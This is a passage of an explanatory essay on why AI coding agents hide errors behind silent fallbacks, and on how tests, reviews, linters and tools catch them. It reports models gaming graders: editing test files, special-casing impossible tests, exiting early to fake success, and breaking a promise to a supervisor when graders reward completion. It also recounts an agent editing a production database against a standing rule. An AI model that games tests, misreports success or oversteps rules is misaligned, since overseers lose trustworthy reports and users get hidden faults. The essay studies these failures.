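A test that compares the total with the correct amount gives all eight programs a reward of 0. The four with the invented rate fail because their totals are wrong, and the others fail because they have no total, so the rewards favor neither group. A stricter test can therefore remove the reward for hiding an error without creating one for reporting it.

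The effect of a whole training run depends on how many tasks favor each behavior. Suppose that in 12 tasks out of 100, the test triggers the error and only a program that uses a default passes, while in 3 tasks only a program that raises the exception passes. In the other 85, both kinds of program get the same reward, usually because nothing goes wrong during the test. Suppression will then become more common, because more tasks reward it than penalize it.

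Training still favours suppression if only two of the eight programs, rather than four, suppress the error and pass. Those two get an advantage of about +1.73 each, and the other six get about -0.58. But if none of the eight suppresses the error, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model could first learn to swallow the occasional exception by imitating human code, and rewards for passing the tests could then make it do so often.

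Tests can also reward a model for hiding its own mistakes, even when they check the final total. Suppose the model has misspelt `get_rate`, and every invoice in the test is in dollars. Without an exception handler, the job fails the test. With a broad handler and a default rate of 1.0, it returns the right total and passes without ever looking up a rate.

The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish the different kinds of task. If it can, it may learn to suppress errors where that is rewarded and to raise exceptions where the test requires them. People outside the companies also don't know how common each kind of task is in real training. Programmers probably write more tests for what a program should do than for how it should fail, but most ordinary tests probably never trigger an error.

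### What models learn from tests and graders

Reinforcement learning on tests can teach a model to fake success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks with rewards that depended on unit tests. The models, versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks.

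The researchers used tasks that included a test no honest solution could pass to check whether the cheating persisted after their own further training. The Redwood version of gpt-oss-120b passed the impossible test 39 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the ordinary version, mostly by writing a special case into the solution, like the function that returns the wrong answer when checking whether 7 is prime.

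An even easier trick would be to end the program before the tests run, with an exit code of zero, which signals success. If the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's output) checked only the exit code, it would give full marks, and training would make this false report of success more likely. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier OpenAI research in which reasoning models trained on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat.

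The researchers, most of whom work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, mainly studied whether a model changes its behaviour when it learns something new about its grader. They wrote large collections of invented memos, articles and style guides in which one of four authorities preferred a certain way of writing Python. The authorities were an OpenAI code grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

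One of the three conventions concerned error handling. The choice was between code that wraps operations in `try` and `except` blocks, catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, and code that fails fast, with an unguarded `raise` or with `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. The other two conventions concerned quotation marks and ways of building a list. The paper treats all three as matters of style with no correct answer, though Shore and Karpathy would probably disagree about error handling.

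For each pair of authorities, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned from about 4,600 documents that the grader preferred `try` and `except`, and from the same number of other documents that users preferred code that fails fast. For the second copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. Training on documents about the grader alone would have given ambiguous results, because a model might infer that users also wanted `try` and `except` and write them for the users' sake.

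Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers recorded whether each program used the defensive style. If the first copy used it in 70 per cent of programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons, they converted each share `p` to log-odds, `log(p / (1 - p))`, before subtracting, because a share near 0 per cent has little room to fall and a share near 100 per cent has little room to rise.

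They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning and without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whichever authority it conflicted with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. These figures average all three conventions, so they don't show how much of the increase came from error handling. The increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

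On short Python tasks, both of Redwood's models showed a larger gap in the grader's favour than the ordinary versions of the same models. This held for all three conventions, including the use of `try` and `except` to handle errors. But in one of the longer tasks, Kimi K2.5 almost never used `try` and `except`, with or without Redwood's training and whatever the documents had said about graders. The paper's most prominent figure, an increase from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, applies only to the way of building lists.

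The study by Højmark and colleagues supports one step in the reward argument: models can learn what a grader prefers and write their error handling to match, even when they have also learned that users prefer the opposite. It doesn't show that real graders favour fallbacks, because the researchers made up the preferences in the documents. If real training teaches a model to expect graders to pass any code that keeps running, the model may write such code for a user who would rather see the exception.

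The count of programs with `try` and `except` doesn't measure hidden errors, though. In one example, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that the leadership liked this style. When it then had to replace "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, it planned in its reasoning to use a separate `try` block for each step, an exception for input of the wrong type and a fallback for other problems. A program like that would report some errors and hide others, but the count would show only that it was defensive.

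Another experiment in the paper is closer to false success. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a particular editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The latest o3 version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For the earliest version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So by the end of this training run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader.

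All of this comes from a single run of one older model, but signs of the same thing have appeared in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

### What the model knows and what the prompt says

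If a model is given only the task "write `get_rate`", it has no information about what the caller needs, so it may add a default value because that looks like the safer guess. A human programmer may start with just as little information but can often ask for more.

There is weak evidence against the idea that models suppress errors mainly because they can't see the code that calls their functions. If that were the main cause, models that write isolated functions should suppress more errors than agents that can open the rest of the program. But the models' isolated functions in the CoderEval experiment rarely contained an exception handler of any kind, while agents with access to whole projects seem to swallow exceptions more often than people do. The evidence is weak because these were different models doing different work. A much better test, and an easy one to run, would be to have one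 model write the same function with and without the calling code, and to make the lookup fail each time.

Prompts can also cause a model to hide errors. The CoderEval researchers instructed models to avoid exceptions, and a model that obeyed would hide errors as a result. Users may encourage this without realizing it by asking for a script that is "production-ready" or handles every case. Coding tools also add their own instructions, which users often don't see.

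Højmark and colleagues also tested how far a prompt can control coding style. They stated the preferences of two authorities in the prompt and ordered the model to please one of them above all else. The model consistently wrote in whichever style that authority preferred. Without such an order, models often ignored the stated preferences and just did the task, unless the prompt also told them to think the preferences through. This may be why the Hacker News commenter's standing rule against catch-all handlers worked only some of the time.

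Prompts can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes hide failures even when the instructions forbid it, as the research agent in *MLR-Bench* did. From what is public, Goedecke's unwanted fallbacks and the workarounds in Twiss's test are also hard to blame on a request for robust code.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

The most direct way to tell whether a model copied the habit from its training data or learned it from rewards is to give the same tasks to the base model and its post-trained version. If the base model writes `rate = 1.0` as often as the post-trained one, post-training didn't cause the habit. Parris calls this kind of comparison one of the most important next steps.

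Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is difficult because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared the two versions of two small models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The base versions solved more problems that their counterparts missed when the task was to fill a gap in existing code, while the instruction-tuned versions had the advantage when the task was to complete a program. A study of error handling that used only one of these formats could therefore mistake a difference in skill at that format for a difference in how the models tend to handle errors.

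The same paper also examines how the models fail, using samples of 50 failed answers. Redundant code rose from 2 per cent of Qwen's sample before instruction tuning to 4 per cent after it, which could be a single extra program. Failed answers are also unsuitable for finding hidden errors, because a program that suppresses an error often passes its tests and so is left out of the sample.

Højmark and colleagues measured how often four saved versions of o3 from reinforcement learning used `try` and `except` on short Python tasks, before training them on any invented documents. All four had similar rates, close to one end of the scale, so this stretch of training apparently didn't change the habit much. This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily adds handlers, but it isn't strong. The tasks, such as picking out the names that begin with A, had hardly any errors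 to catch, and the earliest version had already been through some of the training.

No published study seems to have compared base and post-trained models on whether their code hides errors. AI companies have the saved versions needed for this comparison, and outsiders could start with open models whose developers have released both.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show which part of post-training was responsible. To find out, someone could repeat Improta and colleagues' experiment with tests in place of training examples, training two copies of one model on the same tasks. The tests for one copy would pass any job that finished, while the tests for the other would also break the lookup and require the exception. If the reward argument is right, the first copy should hide more errors than the second, including in programs unlike any it wrote during training.

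## How hidden errors pass tests and review, and what they do in use

Suppose an agent writes the version of the invoice job that logs a warning and uses a rate of 1.0 when a lookup fails. The project's tests run on it, somebody may read the change, and then the job runs every night until the yen service stops responding. Someone could notice the invented rate at any of these stages, but often nobody does, for ordinary reasons.

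### Which tests catch the invented rate

Four tests show the difference between that version and the plain one with no handler:

| Test | No handler | Uses 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar invoices for 40 and 60 add up to 100 | Passes | Passes |
| With the rate service working, 15,000 yen comes to 100 dollars | Passes | Passes |
| With the lookup failing, the total is a number | Fails | Passes |
| With the lookup failing, the job raises `RateLookupError` | Passes | Fails |

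In the first two tests every lookup succeeds, so both versions behave the same. The third test makes the lookup fail but accepts any number. The version that reports the error fails this test and the one that hides it passes, so the test is worse than no test. Someone who never wants the job to crash could easily write it in good faith.

Only the fourth test catches the invented rate. If the job is in a file called `billing.py`, the test takes four lines:

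```python
def test_failed_lookup_reaches_the_caller():
    with patch("billing.get_rate", side_effect=RateLookupError):
        with pytest.raises(RateLookupError):
            total_in_dollars([Invoice("JPY", 15000)])
```

Here `patch` replaces `get_rate` with a stand-in that always raises the exception, and `pytest.raises` makes the test fail unless the exception propagates out of the job.

The hard part is thinking of a test that would expose the error. An agent that considers an exchange rate of 1.0 a sensible default might test the handler by checking that 15,000 yen converts to 15,000 dollars when the rate lookup fails. That test would pass, and anyone who later removed the default would see the test fail and might put the default back.

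The second test is still useful because it catches a misspelt `get_rate` behind a broad handler, which a test with only dollar invoices would miss.

### How often tests reach agents' error handling

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by AI coding agents from the AIDev dataset, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6 per cent also changed tests.

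Even when a change comes without new tests, the project's existing tests may run its new lines. The researchers ran each project's tests and recorded which of the agent's added lines they reached. They could do this only for accepted pull requests in projects they managed to build, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. The existing tests ran 61.5 per cent of the new lines in Java but only 27 per cent in Python. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the new lines.

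The agents' own tests didn't help much. Of the 605 Python pull requests that included test changes, only 136 had a larger share of their new lines run by tests as a result. Most of the others added tests for code other than the lines the agent had just written. In Java, the share rose in 23 of 64 such pull requests, but in many of the rest, existing tests already ran every new line.

The researchers also calculated a miss rate for each kind of code, which is the share of new executable lines that no old or new test ran. The rate for `try` and `catch` code was 86 per cent in Java and 81 per cent in Python.

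The Java figure represents 37 of only 43 lines, from projects that were smaller than most in the dataset. The Python figure is more reliable because it comes from 1,356 lines, but it is less striking because tests also missed 63 per cent of ordinary assignments in Python, compared with 16 per cent in Java. The researchers classified each line by the innermost construct around it, so a line such as `rate = 1.0` inside a handler presumably counted as an assignment, and the rates for `try` and `catch` probably describe mostly the lines that open those blocks. But if no test reaches the line that opens a handler, none reaches the lines inside it.

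Tests were about as likely to miss code that reports errors. They missed 82 per cent of the statements that raise an exception in Python and 68 per cent of those in Java. The study therefore shows that tests would often miss a bad handler, but not that agents write bad handlers. The researchers compared languages and kinds of code but didn't measure human pull requests from the same projects, so agents may test their error handling at least as much as people do.

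A test can run a line without checking what it does. The third test in the table runs the handler with the invented rate, so a coverage tool would count it as covered. Tests ran 19 per cent of the `try` and `except` lines in Python, and the share with a test that would fail on an invented value must be lower.

### Models that review their own code

Many programmers now have a model review code before, or instead of, a person. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a blogger had five models write code for ten situations that often cause trouble in production, then had each review its own code in the same session. In these open-ended reviews, the models caught the critical deployment problems 13 per cent of the time. When the blogger asked directly about the situation that would cause the failure, they diagnosed the problem every time.

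The method note at the end of *The Bug That Shipped* lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. It reports more than 3,700 trials by March 2026, while the main text reports 3,000.

One task was to write a function that retries a failed web request, waiting one second, then two, then four. If a service goes down, all its clients wait for the same intervals and can retry in waves that keep it overloaded. The remedy is to make each wait slightly random. The models caught the problem in 4 to 63 per cent of their own reviews, depending on the model. All explained it perfectly when asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once.

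That question gives away most of the answer, as the blogger more or less admits, so part of the gap between 13 and 100 per cent comes from replacing an open question with a strong hint. Even so, the models had the knowledge and usually left it out unless prompted, which matters if the person asking for the review doesn't know what to ask about.

However, the 13 per cent isn't a detection rate for hidden errors. None of the three problems that the post describes at length is one. The retry function overloads a service. A scheduler that runs on two servers sends every email twice and may charge customers twice. A function that exports a database table loads all 500 million rows into memory, so the operating system kills it, which is at least visible. (A model had praised the export code for reading the rows one at a time, which it didn't do, so a favourable review is not much reassurance.)

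The post says models catch missing error handling and other faults within the code "relatively reliably", and one review of the scheduler listed silent exceptions among its concerns. The post gives no rate for either. If anything, the trials suggest models are better at spotting a silent exception than a deployment problem.

The retry function also has a small error-handling fault that the post doesn't discuss. Suppose the first attempt gets an error response from the server and the next two time out. The function then returns the first response and discards both timeouts, so the caller gets no exception and can detect the failure only by checking the response's status code. One model reviewed this function and concluded that "the logic is sound".

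### The claim that a model missed 43 findings in 44

Parris makes a much stronger claim about models as reviewers. He reports that MiniMax-M2, the only model he tried, under-reported problems, flagging one for every 44 his scanner flagged. The ratio matches the results for one folder of 28 files, in which the scanner had 222 findings and the model had 5. Both counts come from the largest of the six AI-assisted systems where he first noticed hidden errors.

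The two counts probably don't measure the same thing. The scanner counts every suspicious place in the code, while Parris asked the model for results organised by check. In one file, the scanner had 34 findings and the model had 6, but the scanner's 34 came from 7 failed checks, and the model also failed the file on 5 of those. Prompt length is another problem. When Parris gave the model the whole system, it reported nothing, while the scanner reported 3,297 findings, but the prompt had cut off part of the code. He says only the single-file comparisons were free of this.

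He made three of those comparisons. In the file with 34 findings, the model passed 2 of the 7 checks that the scanner had failed. It passed all 7 in another file and all 8 in the third. In total, the model disagreed with the scanner on 17 of 22 failed checks, including those for swallowed exceptions and fallbacks.

Parris calls each disagreement "suppression" by the model, which assumes that the scanner was right. It probably was right about many of the swallowed exceptions, because a program can recognise a broad handler that does nothing. Whether a fallback weakens a guarantee is a matter of judgement, and the model may sometimes have judged better than the scanner. A person would have to read the three files to decide which was right. Parris concludes that the habit of hiding failures extends from writing code to evaluating it, but a weak or inattentive reviewer would produce the same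 numbers. The comparison is only exploratory, as he says.

*ImpossibleBench* offers better evidence on models as reviewers, because a model whose code passes an impossible test has probably cheated. The models that reviewed repairs to real software missed a good deal of the cheating, but a far smaller share than 43 cases in 44.

### Human review and later fixes

The handler in the invoice job looks careful to a human reviewer. It catches the right exception, logs a message and keeps the job running. To see the problem, the reviewer has to ask what a rate of 1.0 means for a yen invoice, and the changed lines don't mention yen.

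*Who Finishes the Job* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4 per cent of agentic pull requests have no recorded human review. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes a related gap in vibe coding, where users ask for changes based on what they see on the screen while agents work on the code. A total that is 298,000 dollars too high may look normal on the screen.

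For each accepted pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes to at least one of the same files within the next 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change or only touched the same file. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 90 per cent of the corrections the model had identified were real.

Of 4,505 agentic pull requests, 4.5 per cent needed such a fix. Over a shorter period that covered both agents and people, the rates were 3.7 per cent for agents and 2.3 per cent for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

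The study has no category for error handling, so it can't show how many of these fixes concerned a swallowed exception or a bad default. Its 30-day limit also makes hidden errors hard to find. If the yen service fails on one night in 60, the chance that the bad handler runs at least once in 30 nights is `1 - (59/60)^30`, or about 40 per cent. Otherwise, there is no wrong total to notice before the period ends. When the handler does run, somebody still has to spot the error, trace it to the job and correct it in time. A low fix rate can therefore mean either good code or faults that nobody has found yet.

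It is also unclear whether longer review would help. Across all the agentic pull requests, those that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and received fewer review comments. Within individual repositories, however, pull requests with more comments needed fixes more often, probably because difficult changes draw more comments and more often go wrong.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, casts some doubt on the idea that AI-written changes need more fixing. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, and defects in the earlier code shouldn't affect that. The estimated difference between the two effects is 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p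 = 0.78), so people who use AI seem simply to have been busier.

That study couldn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, so it links the two only loosely. Busyness explains less of the result from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because their judge had to confirm that each fix corrected the earlier change. Still, people may run and inspect code more while actively developing it, and so find its faults sooner. Agentic pull requests probably need somewhat more fixing than human ones in the projects Takerngsaksiri's team studied, but hidden errors may explain little of the difference.

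### Outages and access checks that fail open

The best evidence that bad error handling does serious harm predates coding agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. These systems store or process data across many machines. Their designers meant all five to keep working when individual components failed (Colyer, 2016, *Simple testing can prevent most critical failures*).

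Some of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. Tsai's *Lessons Learned From Reading Postmortems* quotes the programmer Dan Luu's summary of 48 critical failures, which attributes 92 per cent of them (about 44) to errors that the software handled incorrectly. In each case, the software's response let the error grow into an outage or a loss of data.

The 92 per cent is the share of catastrophes that began with bad error handling, whether or not the handler hid the error. It includes, for example, handlers that shut down a whole cluster because of a minor fault. It also doesn't show how often bad handlers cause catastrophes. If 44 of a system's 5,000 faulty handlers cause a disaster, that is fewer than 1 in 100, even if those 44 account for nearly all the disasters. Most of the others may never run.

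People wrote all of this code, and their tests had the same gap that Dipongkor and colleagues found in agentic pull requests. According to *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, "even without an understanding of the software design". Some of the worst handlers were evidently simple enough for a program to recognise, since the researchers also drew three rules from the bugs and built a checker, Aspirator, to find code that breaks them.

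In security software, a bad handler can let in an intruder. Suppose the company that runs the invoice job checks who may approve a payment:

```python
def may_approve_payment(user):
    try:
        return permissions.allows(user, "approve_payment")
    except PermissionServiceError:
        return True
```

The function gives the right answer for everyone while the permission service works, but if the service fails, anyone can approve a payment. Security engineers call this failing open. shoulder.dev's *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10:2025)* lists security checks that stop working under high load as a sign of this weakness, so an attacker may be able to get past the check by overloading the permission service.

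Changing `True` to `False` closes the security hole but still hides the error. A manager who should be able to approve the payment is refused and can't tell that the service is down. Raising the exception is more informative, provided that the caller treats it as a refusal. *A10/Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions*, an unofficial guide, advises that every handler around a security control should deny access by default. So a silent default can be acceptable in this case if it denies access.

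The title of that guide comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of the ten most important security risks in web applications. The 2025 edition added mishandled exceptional conditions as the tenth category. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* is the category's entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, the category covers 24 kinds of weakness, including checks that fail open, and many of them were previously treated as only code quality problems.

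The new category shows that security specialists take error handling seriously, but it doesn't measure how common hidden errors are. It also includes nearly the opposite fault, error messages that reveal too much to an attacker. It applies to all web software, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A silent fallback can open a similar hole without any access check. *Live-trading hardening* (2026), a developer's notes on preparing a trading program for real money, mentions a silent fallback for a signing secret, a value that proves an approval is genuine. The fallback would have let attackers forge wallet approvals using only the public source code. A security review caught it before any reported harm. The program would have appeared to work normally, since the fallback could sign approvals as well as the real secret.

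### Incidents in AI-written software

Very little evidence links harm in use to error handlers that a model wrote. Incident reports usually name the component that failed but seldom record who wrote the code. Even when they do, comparing models with people would require knowing how many handlers each had written in the same system.

Survey evidence is consistent with hidden errors but doesn't establish them. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic study in which technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's at review, yet a large majority of organisations had had at least one production failure tied to such code in the past six months. According to the study, AI-generated code also causes close to twice as many critical problems in use as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed. Hidden errors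 could explain why code looks good in review and fails later, but so could heavy load or calls to outdated functions, both of which the article mentions. New Relic benefits from this conclusion because it sells software for monitoring programs in use, and managers' survey answers don't measure how many faults occurred.

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) provides a far more useful record, though a small one. Meiklejohn builds an app for live-music fans with several AI agents and has an agent log every mistake in a database. Of 64 incidents, 13 are labeled "silent failure suppression", his term for a hidden or swallowed failure. An incident can have several labels, and the most common one, for shipping untested work, applies to 31. The record covers one developer's project, with no human-written version for comparison.

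His main example is a feature that should mark a concert as live when it starts. Once a minute, the program searches the scheduled concerts and compares each start time with the clock. It launched on 21 March 2026 and did nothing, because the server lacked the files that define time zones. The program couldn't work out the local time for any concert, so it skipped them all without logging an error. Five days later, a mismatch between two data types made the search return no concerts, again without an error, and two days of concerts passed before anyone noticed.

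On 2 April the feature failed again. The program was ignoring any show that lacked a start time or map coordinates for its venue. Of 684 scheduled shows, 204 had no coordinates, partly because an agent's earlier attempt to add them had failed silently. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that a concert was already under way, and it marked that show as live by hand in the production database. This broke a standing rule and removed the chance to see whether the repaired program could mark the show itself.

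The repair replaced one way of hiding missing data with another. Instead of skipping incomplete shows, the program now assumed New York time if the coordinates were missing and a 7 pm start if the time was. The next evening's concert was in the database twice, because another AI tool had added a second entry under a slightly different venue name. The real entry had a start time of 7.30 pm, but the duplicate had none, so the program marked the duplicate as live at 7. The live chat opened on a page with no attendees, and the people who had signed up for the real show got no notification.

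A scan for bad exception handlers would probably have missed most of this. Conditions in a database query made the program skip the incomplete shows, and the 7 pm default was an ordinary substitute for a missing value. Meiklejohn found the fault that evening because he was watching the concert at home and the app still listed it as scheduled.

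## Instructions, tools and tests that make errors visible

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to hide errors. The programmer whose example function returned 0 after a failed database query gives coding agents a few standing rules. The program should stop early and visibly if an assumption it depends on turns out to be false. Errors should go up to the caller instead of ending as a warning inside a handler. The agent shouldn't check for data that should always exist, and it should never invent a default after an error. The last rule forbids the exchange rate of 1.0 in the invoice job. The rule about data that should exist covers lookups like `config.get("price", 0)`, even though they contain no error handler.

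OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for developers who use the company's coding models, has a similar rule under the label "Tight error handling". The version for GPT-5.3-Codex forbids broad error handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the model to propagate or surface errors. OpenAI presumably wrote the rule because its models sometimes do these things, but the rule doesn't show how often they do them or whether it works.

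Under the same list, the model must follow the code base's existing conventions and explain any departure from them. In a project full of handlers that swallow exceptions, these two rules conflict, and either following that convention or departing from it would be defensible.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of one agent on the same tasks with and without such a rule. *Seeker* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment, which gave models and human programmers four increasingly detailed prompts for 100 pieces of Java code that were likely to fail. A plain reminder to watch for exceptions did little for either group. Naming the likely exception types helped slightly, explaining how the code could fail helped much more, and adding a strategy for handling the failure gave the best results. So a request to "handle errors properly" is probably too vague to help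 much. However, the researchers were trying to improve `try` and `catch` blocks, and a prompt that does that may not reduce hidden errors.

Agents don't always follow instructions. They failed to follow 67 per cent of the logging requests that Ouatiti and colleagues examined, though the sample was tiny. To deal with this problem, one programmer adds a second pass in which the model rereads its changes and replaces any placeholder returned after a failure with a descriptive exception. He finds that models often can't follow every instruction at the first attempt but can recognise the lapse afterwards. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up, since GPT-5 cheated far less in *ImpossibleBench* once it could flag a faulty task.

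A fair test of any such rule would make the rate lookup fail in some tasks and something trivial fail in others. If the test included only serious failures, a model that raises exceptions everywhere would score very well.

### What a linter can see

A linter is a static analyser that programmers run routinely, often before a project accepts a change. Linters commonly have rules against broad, empty and bare exception handlers. A bare handler, written `except:` in Python, names no exception type, so it catches even the exception that Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program.

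Here is how those rules apply to five ways of writing the handler around the rate lookup:

| Handler | Rules that can flag it | Hides a failed lookup? |
|---|---|---|
| `except:` with `pass` | Bare, empty | Yes |
| `except Exception:` with `rate = 1.0` | Broad | Yes |
| `except Exception:` with a log message and `raise` | Broad, in a strict linter | No |
| `except RateLookupError:` with `pass` | Empty | Yes |
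| `except RateLookupError:` with `rate = 1.0` | None | Yes |

The handlers with `pass` leave `rate` at its value from the previous invoice. That invoice was probably in dollars, so the yen invoice still gets a rate of 1.0.

The last handler passes all three rules because it names the right exception and does something in response. A linter would need data on the yen's value to flag it.

*ADK Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write agents with various development kits, scans their code for more than 40 suspicious patterns before running it. One pattern is `except Exception` without a `raise`, because such a handler discards the information needed to diagnose a failure. Handlers that re-raise the exception hide nothing, so the rule doesn't flag them. The scan needs almost no computation, since it neither runs the program nor calls a model.

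The benchmark also rejects programs that nominally use the required kit but do all the work through direct calls to a model or web service. These calls resemble the substitute methods that Goedecke complained about. A scan can find them here because the benchmark's designers know which method each program should use.

A company could write its own rule in the same way, such as one that flags any handler that assigns a number. This rule would catch `rate = 1.0`, but it would also flag `retries = 0`, which is usually harmless, and miss `rate = DEFAULT_RATES[currency]`, which may be just as wrong.

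An agent that has to satisfy a linter can remove a warning while the code still hides an error. Suppose the linter flags an `except Exception` handler that falls back to a rate of 1.0. The smallest edit that removes the warning is to change `Exception` to `RateLookupError`. This improves the code, because a misspelt `get_rate` will now stop the job, but a failed lookup still produces the invented rate, and the linter no longer flags it. A fall in linter warnings is therefore weak evidence that a project hides fewer errors.

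### Tools that write better handlers

Other researchers have tried to improve the handlers themselves. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) had models write code for 92 Java tasks in which exceptions could occur, and two of its authors read the results. The three main faults they found were missing handling, incorrect handling (such as catching the wrong type), and "abuse of try-catch statements". So the complaint that models write too many handlers is at least two years older than Karpathy's post. The paper's method, KPC, repeatedly checks the code against documentation of which exceptions each operation can raise, and has the model rewrite it.

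Seeker, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, divides the work among five agents. The first splits a program into manageable pieces. The second marks the lines that could fail, and the third looks up which exceptions they might raise in a catalogue based on Java's 433 standard exception types. The fourth ranks the candidates:

`grade = a * likelihood + b * suitability`

Here `likelihood` is how probable and serious the exception is, `suitability` is how well the catalogue's suggested response fits, and `a` and `b` are weights. The last agent writes handlers for exceptions with a high enough grade. There is no separate step for deciding whether to pass an exception to the caller instead.

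Zhang and colleagues tested Seeker on 750 pieces of Java code from real projects. Seeker found 91 per cent of the places that needed attention, compared with 13 per cent for an ordinary prompt and 56 per cent for the best earlier tool. It chose a correct exception type 79 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary prompt. A language model acting as reviewer approved 92 per cent of Seeker's handlers and 24 per cent of those from the ordinary prompt. The paper gives GPT-4o as an example of a reviewer, and Seeker's best results also came from GPT-4o, so the model may have been judging its own output.

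On 50 real software repairs involving exceptions, Seeker's advantage was much smaller. It completed 26 per cent, while another agent using the same model completed 19 per cent, a difference of three or four repairs.

The bigger problem is that Seeker treats some handlers as good even though they suppress errors by the definitions used here. The paper's main example is a function that trims a piece of text and prints it. If the text is missing, Java raises an exception, which the caller would receive. Seeker wraps the line in a handler that prints "NullPointer" and returns normally, so the caller receives no sign of the error. The catalogue's sample response to a failed file operation likewise prints a message and a stack trace, then carries on.

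This follows from the researchers' deliberate choice to treat a `try` and `catch` block in the function itself as the best practice. They argue that some code has to catch an exception eventually. But it matters which code does, because the caller usually has more information about what the failure means.

### Copying the handlers that people wrote

CatchAll gives the model more information about the surrounding program. In *CATCHALL*, Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 120,000 exception handlers from 3,200 Android projects and recorded which operations appeared with which exceptions. For a new piece of code, CatchAll traces the functions it uses across the project's files and predicts the exception type. It then finds the 20 most similar human-written handlers, has a model extract a common pattern from them, and fills in that pattern for the new code.

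The researchers compared it with earlier methods on 1,000 handlers from the collection and on 100 others that they could run. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Method | Passed its tests | Right exception type | Match with the human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13% | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| KPC | 9% | 41.1% | 18.2% |
| Seeker | 15% | 34.8% | 43.3% |
| RepoCoder | 25% | 40.2% | 48.0% |
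| CatchAll | 29% | 53.6% | 60.1% |

RepoCoder is a general tool for completing code using other files in the project. CatchAll beat it in the tests by four cases out of 100, which could easily be chance. CatchAll's lead over the ordinary prompt is more convincing.

In Tao and colleagues' test, Seeker did little better than the ordinary prompt and was worse at choosing the exception type. This suggests that Seeker's own results won't carry over to every project, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since Tao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used different code.

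The study also has a problem with its dates. The researchers say they excluded projects updated after each model's training cutoff, to avoid testing models on their own training data. That would keep the older projects, which are more likely to be in that data. The error would affect every method that used the same model, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

The last column of the table shows why human handlers are a poor standard. The researchers labelled what each handler does, such as logging, retrying, recovering or raising the exception again, and scored the overlap:

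`match = responses in both / responses in either`

Suppose the human version of the invoice job logs the failed lookup and substitutes 1.0, which counts as logging and recovery. A model that does the same scores 2/2, or 1. Another model logs the failure and raises the exception again. Its code shares one of three distinct responses with the human version, so it scores 1/3, although only its code passes the error to the caller. If the human handlers in the collection suppress errors, a tool can improve its score by learning to suppress them too.

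Many human-written exception handlers have faults. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that up to 62.91 per cent of handlers break accepted rules, for example by catching exceptions too broadly. Both teams tried to select good projects, but popular projects also contain bad handlers. CatchAll's instructions to the model even include a sample pattern that logs the exception and assigns a default value, which is how the invoice job goes wrong.

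The same bias may have counted against KPC, which chose the right exception type more often than Seeker did, yet passed fewer tests and had by far the lowest match with human responses. Tao and colleagues attribute this to KPC simply raising the exception again. They consider that a serious limitation, and in some of their Android cases they are probably right. In one, an app reads the text of a post from an editor that may not be ready. CatchAll's handler gets the text by another route, so the app can carry on. This is good recovery if the other route returns the same text, but if it returns an empty string, the app could replace the user's draft with blank text.

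### Specifying when code must fail

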